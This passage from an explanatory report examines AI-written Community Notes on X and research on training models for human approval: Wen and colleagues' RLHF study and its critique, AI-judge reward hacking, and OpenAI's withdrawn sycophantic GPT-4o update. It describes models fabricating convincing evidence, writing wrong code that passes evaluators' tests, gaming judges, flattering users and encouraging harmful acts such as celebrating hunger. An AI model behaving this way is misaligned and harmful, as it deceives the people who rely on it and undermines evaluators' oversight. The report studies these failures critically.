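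X softens the rule by excluding notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict from the two-week hit rate, so a writer doesn't lose much by correcting an obscure post. The exclusion doesn't help writers who correct partisan rumours, because those notes tend to get plenty of ratings but no verdict.

### The results for June 2026

The Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those that gained Helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as all other writers combined, partly because deleted notes stop collecting ratings.

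The system was also fast. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up, its note came first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, since 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no human note. They infer that contributors saw the AI note and thought it was good enough that they didn't need to write their own. Some of those contributors might have written a note if the AI had not written one first. Still, the number of Helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers, so AI writers probably added many corrections. These June figures leave out collaborative notes, in which contributors rate a draft by an AI system. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes that separate format.

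The evaluation measures statuses, deletions, ratings, views and speed, but includes no independent measure of accuracy. Miller and colleagues use "low quality" to describe notes that raters rejected or the writer deleted. They cite the *JAMA* audit of vaccine notes as evidence that Community Notes are accurate, but that audit covers a period that ended almost two years before X admitted AI writers. The June results therefore don't show whether the Community Writer's notes were more or less accurate than human notes.

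X has already set up much of what a proper test would need by letting the Community Writer submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok note on a random 10% of posts. Fact-checkers could assess these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If the CN Grok notes had higher ratings but more errors, that would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. If they had fewer errors, that would support the hope that raters can teach a model to be accurate. The two models also have different instructions, so training might not explain every difference between their notes.

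### A field test against human notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker, who both worked on the 2025 proposal, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

Li and Bakker did not train this writer on ratings. Grok searched for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. Only the final check, with ClaimOpinion, drew on past ratings, although they also instructed the system to look for sources from across the political spectrum so that more people would accept its notes. The test is therefore good evidence of how raters respond to capable AI writing, but provides little evidence of what further training on their responses would do.

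The AI did worse on the simplest measure, with 13.1% of its notes gaining Helpful status compared with 18.0% of human notes. But X offered AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes tended to arrive later. A typical AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a human note. Laprevotte's formula shows that X gives a note with fewer ratings a lower score, even if people like it equally well.

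Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1, adjusting for how generous each rater was. Raters in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which they rated about 0.79 on average. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, those on the left also rated AI notes about 0.10 higher, but those on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher.

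A second analysis recalculated the note scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

The tags give some idea of why raters preferred the AI notes. The first row of the table shows a share of the favourable ratings, and the other rows show shares of the critical ones. A "Somewhat Helpful" rating can count as both favourable and critical.

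| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters had some grounds for preferring the AI's sources. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. Sites in AI notes averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, and those in human notes averaged 3.21. The grades covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones, partly because many of the rest led to social media posts. People cited X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI. A post on X can be the best source if it contains the original video, so the human notes may have had better sources than the grades suggest. The grades also don't measure whether a note reports its source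 faithfully.

The "Incorrect" tag is the closest measure of accuracy, and it shows no clear difference between AI and human notes, though their accuracy may still have differed. The reported test implies a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points around the 1.4-point gap, so raters could be anywhere from slightly less likely to about 4 points more likely to tick "Incorrect" for AI notes. The percentages also leave out favourable ratings. AI notes attracted a smaller share of critical ratings, so the share of all raters who called them incorrect may have been lower than for human notes.

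More seriously, the tag records only the errors that raters noticed. AI and human notes could receive it equally often even if AI notes contained more errors that were harder to spot, or fewer that were easier to spot. Only an independent check of the notes could distinguish these cases.

The results count against the theory that raters simply reward easy reading. The AI notes were a third longer than the human notes and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with seventh grade. Raters ticked "clear" equally often for both. They seem to have liked a neutral tone and visible sourcing. The AI's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories. Li and Bakker suggest this is because authoritative sources are plentiful on those subjects. That is plausible, but Wu and colleagues found that a quarter of Helpful notes on health failed a check against their sources.

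Li and Bakker tested only their own writer. They refer readers to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a descriptive analysis of every AI writer on X.

### A success rate of 88.8%

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reached a more enthusiastic conclusion. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X gave Helpful status to 18.0% of them, against 8.9% of human notes. Because most notes never get a verdict, Purnell also calculated a "Verdict Success Rate":

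success rate = Helpful notes / (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 5,673 of 6,391 AI notes (88.8%) and 35,118 of 51,248 human notes (68.5%). Purnell calls this rate a signal of quality. It is a fair measure of how often raters approve a note once they reach a verdict, but it doesn't measure how often notes are correct. It also excludes the 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes that had no verdict, including those on which raters split along political lines.

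A writer can also raise its success rate by deleting notes early. Suppose 20 of a writer's notes become Helpful and 10 become Not Helpful, a success rate of 67%. If the writer deletes eight of those 10 before they get a verdict, the rate rises to 91%, although readers see the same notes as before. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer's deletions lower its share of Not Helpful notes in this way. How much deletion affected Purnell's figures depends on how many AI accounts were already doing it by March 2026.

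Purnell's breakdown of the tags resembles the field test's. Among "Not Helpful" ratings, raters ticked "Incorrect" on 31.9% of those for AI notes and 31.6% of those for human notes. Purnell also gives the share of all ratings that were "Not Helpful", which was 31.8% for AI notes and 35.3% for human notes. Raters therefore marked the note incorrect in about 10.1% of all ratings on AI notes, compared with 11.2% on human notes. The AI notes did slightly better, at least on errors that raters noticed.

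Half of the "Not Helpful" ratings on AI notes included the tag "Note not needed". Purnell found that the rejected AI notes were often accurate but missed the point of the post. One correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Training on ratings could reduce such notes without risking accuracy, because raters know whether they wanted a note.

### The errors that reporters found

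CJR found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked important context. One called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president. Raters voted against publishing that note, which is some evidence that they catch AI writers' mistakes, but CJR didn't calculate how often they do.

The note that misdated the Boston protest came from an account that X had named Zesty Walnut Grackle. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from the account between the start of September and mid-November 2025, more than from anyone else. The account later acknowledged the error in a new note with a screenshot of the old one.

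Raters can easily reject a note that gets the president wrong. Better models with good search tools should make fewer such mistakes, so raters will have fewer obvious signs that a writer is unreliable. The remaining errors are likely to be subtler, such as citing a real article that doesn't quite support the claim. CJR's examples come from the first two months of AI note writing, before the version of the Community Writer that Miller and colleagues describe, so they don't establish whether raters catch these subtler errors.

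### People decide, but X writes

X's main answer to worries about AI notes is that people still choose which ones to publish. Miller and colleagues stress that notes by AI writers must pass the same ratings as everyone else's, and X labels these notes as AI-generated on the rating form. According to Indicator, Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, points to the rising number of published AI notes as proof that people "clearly value" them.

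The growing number shows that raters approve of the notes. It would be evidence of accuracy only if raters were good at detecting errors in notes chosen to win approval, and nobody has tested that on X. Human control could also weaken. Purnell proposes making up for the shortage of volunteers by adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings, whose ratings would count for less than human ones. But these raters would learn to overlook whatever people had overlooked, so they would be least useful for catching the errors that matter most here.

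Raters can also only choose among the notes that get written. In *Briefing*, written with Mantzarlis, DiResta (2026) reports that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026, and 55% of all notes that gained Helpful status. It was not clear that X operated these accounts until it published its paper on the system. In May, Indicator had described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Community Notes was meant to stop X from deciding what counts as misinformation, and DiResta argues that the company has now taken back much of that power.

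Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same quotas as any other AI writer, and they have released its code. DiResta doesn't dispute that the rules are equal but thinks X has advantages in cost and scale. X can run Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the Community Writer's notes become Helpful, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. On that evidence, X's large share comes more from volume than from better notes.

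DiResta built a competing writer for the midterm elections and describes the difficulties in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the program couldn't read many official explanations until a journalist or fact-checker repeated them. Election officials' posts on X were available only for a fee. These obstacles affect accuracy because a writer that can't reach the best source has to use a worse one or write no note.

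If one AI system writes over half of the published notes, it can repeat the same mistake under many posts at once, and raters would have to catch it each time. When thousands of people write notes, their mistakes are mostly different, and other contributors can propose a better note.

The system also increasingly learns from its own output. The recent-notes filter already takes its 200 examples from the Community Writer's past submissions. If X continues to train CN Grok on Helpful notes, the Community Writer will have written many of them. A note containing an error that raters missed could then be used as an example of a good note.

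## An experiment in which training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing

X knows how often raters approved its AI-written notes, but has not published how often those notes were true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both approval and correctness on two other tasks. They trained language models to win approval, then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training. People approved more of the work done after training, although it was hardly ever more correct, and they accepted many more of its wrong answers.

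Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges to produce their over-optimisation curves. Wen and colleagues used people, so their experiment directly tests whether approval and accuracy diverge during training. Their models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, are now very old and far weaker than the chatbots that large companies offer today. Other researchers have also found serious faults in the training set-up.

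### Tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established which answer was correct.

For programming, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a set of hard problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with that problem (34 on average).

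During training, the models earned rewards meant to imitate human approval:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages.
- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot answers.
- **Programming.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

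The programming reward was based on a program's results on two easy tests, which was similar to how people checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward predicted human verdicts better (a correlation of 0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped careless or inaccurate applicants after a practice round. Evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. An answer counted as approved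 if an evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

Wen and colleagues asked these people whether an answer was correct, whereas X asks raters whether a note is helpful. Approval therefore had a better chance of matching accuracy in the experiment than it does in Community Notes, except that the people in the experiment had a time limit.

### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
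|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness (percentage points) | Little or none | −1.8 | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is the most important. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task under either reward, and by about 18 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the trained model making mistakes on harder questions.

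The error rates also show how little approval revealed about the reading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put the reading model's accuracy under the general reward at about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would achieve. When half the answers are right,

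approval rate of right answers − approval rate of wrong answers = 1 − 2 × error rate

Under the general reward, this gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to 4, so approval went from a weak sign of accuracy to a useless one. Under the task-specific reward, again assuming that half the answers were right, the gap went from about +14 points to −17, so people approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

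The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a gullible few: 71% under the task-specific reading reward, 76% under the general one and 90% on programming. Evaluators also tried at least as hard on the trained model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

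### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up after training was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended a wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers saving money. After training, it defended the same wrong answer with a long made-up quotation full of economic estimates, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

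The trained model also quoted real lines that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotations, because an evaluator who looks them up will find them in the passage. Other arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

The evaluators' own tests were a weak check on programs from the trained model. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair, evaluators missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but found the mistake in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%.

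The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on tests, which these programs often passed. The programs contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as code that crashes on unusual inputs.

The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. A reward for passing easy tests favours programs that work on easy inputs, and people tend to try easy inputs. Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. They take this as a warning that detectors built to catch deliberately trained deception may miss deception that arises without such training. The method may also have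 failed because the model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

### Rewarding correctness instead

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with accurate rewards to test whether the flawed ones had caused the problem. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

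When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had when the reward imitated human approval. The researchers used reinforcement learning in both cases, so this is good evidence that the reward caused most of the harm. The rise in correctness also makes a general fault in their training code less likely.

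The comparison is easier to interpret for programming, where evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. In the reading task, the accurate reward depended on the chosen answer and ignored the argument. Training therefore didn't reward the model for arguing well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This explains both why they accepted fewer wrong answers and why approval didn't rise along with correctness. A developer who wanted correct, well-explained answers would need to reward the explanation too, and would again have to decide who judges it.

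### The model had not read most of the story

Chandna and colleagues originally meant to build on the experiment. When they reran the code for the reading task with the general reward, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

The cause was probably missing information. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question, and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would get only about 56 or 57% right, unless it could recognize some wrong answers without the missing text.

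The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The reward therefore did not penalize a convincing invention. A Community Notes rater who never opens the link is in much the same position as these reward models.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original decline did not recur as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore made a large difference to how much training improved accuracy.

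Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, meant to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time they have. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, though the largest AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid them. They still considered the deception unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception directly.

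Hurried raters are realistic, but the reply does not support the original claim that the training procedure was standard. The 2024 paper does not mention that the reward models never saw the stories. A developer who wanted correct answers would also normally let the model read the text it was being asked about. The reading results are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts than of what standard training does.

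The rerun also has a large gap, because Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge any answers. A model can become right more often and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while acceptance of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24, even though they would be more likely to miss any given mistake.

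The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problem. About 35% of the prompts were cut short, and the model could write only 384 tokens of code, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect. The 18-point rise on programming is therefore stronger evidence than the larger rise on reading.

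### Short checks and small models

Three minutes is too short to read 3,700 words, which takes most adults about 15 minutes. Evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of the reading answers even before the model was trained on human approval, so many were probably close to guessing. Wen and colleagues respond that companies often collect ratings from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each answer. They acknowledge that they did not test evaluators with more time or skill.

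Whether the result applies to a rating system therefore depends on how well its raters check what they rate. It plausibly applies to people who rate notes between other posts on their phones, but much less to fact-checkers who can spend an afternoon on a claim.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in larger models. A more capable model can argue more convincingly for a wrong answer, but it can also find the right answer more often. Wen and colleagues expect the problem to extend to other tasks, because human judgement has similar weaknesses there, but they tested only two tasks.

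Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They question whether the same happens in ordinary training on the judgements of paid annotators, who can receive instructions and time to check.

### Newer tests

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the model did have the relevant information. Their AI assistant advised customers of an imaginary online shop, who could see prices but not product features. In different versions, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information about that feature.

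After training to maximise immediate user satisfaction, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters made far more false promises. It claimed that a feature was present 67.9% of the time when its information showed the feature was absent, up from 11.8%, and 84.5% of the time when it had no information about the feature, up from 20.9%. If cases where its information showed the feature was present, showed it was absent, or was missing were equally common, the share of its positive claims supported by that information would fall from about 73% to 39%.

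Liang and colleagues also estimated what the assistant "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that it had become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than much more confused about the products. An AI model classified the assistant's claims, so this part of the study measures how often the assistant made false claims, not how often people would have believed them.

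Experiments from 2026 replace the human evaluators with AI judges, which makes longer training affordable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. An AI judge read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and rewarded the solutions it rated correct. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps.

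| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers only | 61% → 65% | No judge |

Every judge accepted more answers, but none made the model noticeably more accurate. The judges had everything they needed to check the arithmetic, so missing information can't fully explain the gap between approval and correctness. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

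Across twelve combinations of model and judge, the judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to end up approving a smaller share of wrong answers. Wang also repeated the comparison with an accurate reward, which raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points in a test on 500 problems but produced no clear gain for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The judge alone therefore can't explain why the smaller model's accuracy stayed flat.

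Google DeepMind researchers found a similar split in a much more capable model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy on unseen problems rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With training on correct answers, accuracy reached about 77%. Adding a critic to point out flaws to the judge largely prevented the decline.

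This answers the objection that only small, outdated models behave this way, at least when a weaker AI model is the judge. It also narrows the disagreement over the 2024 experiment. Chandna and colleagues saw accuracy and reward rise together, as Kenton and colleagues did at first. A longer run or a weaker judge might have produced a later decline.

A model may not need training in persuasion to fool an AI judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that handle both images and text. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them reject it 12.7 percentage points less often. Explanations written to persuade had almost the same effect, at 12.5 points. If a judge already gives wrong answers credit for plausible explanations, training can make wrong answers more convincing to it just by making such explanations more common.

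AI judges may have different weaknesses from people, and none of these experiments repeats the unusual design of the 2024 study, which had people judge a model's answers before and after training on approval. Newer evidence suggests that people retain some ability to tell when an AI system is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant persuaded participants of a true answer 81% of the time and a false one 48% of the time, even though nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

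In the same study, feedback helped participants who received hints instead of a conversation. They learned the correct answers as they went, and their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%. Community Notes contributors seldom get that kind of feedback, because X judges their ratings by comparing them with other people's.

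## The GPT-4o update that users approved and OpenAI withdrew

Wen and colleagues trained small models to win approval and found that people accepted more of the models' wrong answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on users' approval when 500 million people were using the chatbot each week. It began releasing the updated model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On 28 April, OpenAI started withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

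Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

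Releasing an update is an approval decision, like publishing a note on X. Raters can read a whole note before judging it, but the company decides on an update before anyone has seen the millions of answers it will produce.

### How a second reward could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

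An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 0.7 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

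If thumbs stay at 20% but the model uses its memory to flatter this particular user more skilfully, raising the flattering answer's thumbs score to 1.0, that answer now wins by 0.68 to 0.66. Neither change alone would have made the flattering answer win, so a company that tested them separately would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores, so the example shows only that its explanation is possible.

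In its first, simpler account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change might catch flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval and would not reveal a false answer if the user never discovers the error.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

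| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The trial was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so the new version could be expected to do well on thumbs ratings whether or not its answers had improved. The other two measures were less circular, but they also reflect what users like.

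The expert testers could have provided a more independent check. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not specifically ask the testers to look for it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Their doubts were therefore vague, and the company had to weigh them against two sets of favourable measurements. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

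This is good evidence that a company can follow user approval over better judgement even when it has both. We can't tell from it how closely approval followed accuracy, because OpenAI published no figures on whether the answers users liked were true. We also can't be sure that the trial users liked being flattered, since they might have liked the better memory or fresher data. OpenAI's account of the cause is its own reconstruction, which it described as an early assessment. Testing that account would require retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI has not reported doing.

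User feedback also helped to expose the problem, possibly because compliments that are pleasant in one answer become grating when repeated over many. OpenAI monitored this feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

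OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. Its most direct response to the April mistake was a promise to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.

### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

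Researchers had warned about this kind of reward before the update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as truthfulness, and worked out which features predicted which answer people preferred.

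Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In a separate test, people and reward models usually, but not always, preferred an answer that corrected the user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it.

Sharma and colleagues also showed that a judge's choices depend on what it is asked to judge. To the input of the reward model used to train Claude 2, they added a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-*n* selection with this version produced more truthful answers than with the ordinary one. The reward model could therefore identify some truthful answers that it did not choose without the added conversation.

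Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined three collections of human choices between answers, including votes from Chatbot Arena and the data that Sharma and colleagues had used. In the Sharma data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in the third collection, which researchers had designed to capture diverse values.

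Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in the third collection. How much ratings favour flattery therefore depends on who the raters are, what they are rating and what they are asked.

Most sycophancy may also begin before models are trained on preference ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy before and after preference training in three open models with published training stages. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Before that stage, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, they already had at least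 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward.

This weakens the common claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product. OpenAI was also explaining the difference between two versions of a model that had already been through most of its training. Earlier stages could have made both versions agreeable, and the new reward could have made the updated one even more so.

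OpenAI's suspicion that memory can worsen sycophancy has better support. The company had seen this happen in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when they placed a matching user profile directly before the question.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models still have the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Each model received the same 60 opening messages, in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024, so the April incident did not lead to a general decline in sycophancy,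 nor has competition for users made models steadily more flattering.

One reason may be that users want only a limited amount of flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a version told to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). If this holds more widely, training for approval would tend to keep flattery at a level users are comfortable with.

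Sycophantic advice can still be useful. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who consulted the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those who decided alone. The chatbot favoured their side but also gave them new information.

Making a model less sycophantic than usual may lower its approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. They tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. The ratings below are out of five.

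| Instructions | Correct under pressure | Result with users |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| None | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |
| Agree even when the user is wrong | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

A company that chose among these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one, and it would have little reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that nearly always gave in. But the users discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and never saw the factual questions, so they did not knowingly choose wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its independence, since Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions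 changed both.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Tone and accuracy are also hard to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of changing only a model's tone in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and again with an extra control in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound like a close friend while keeping every fact. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

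The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, and the warmer models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which does not match this average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

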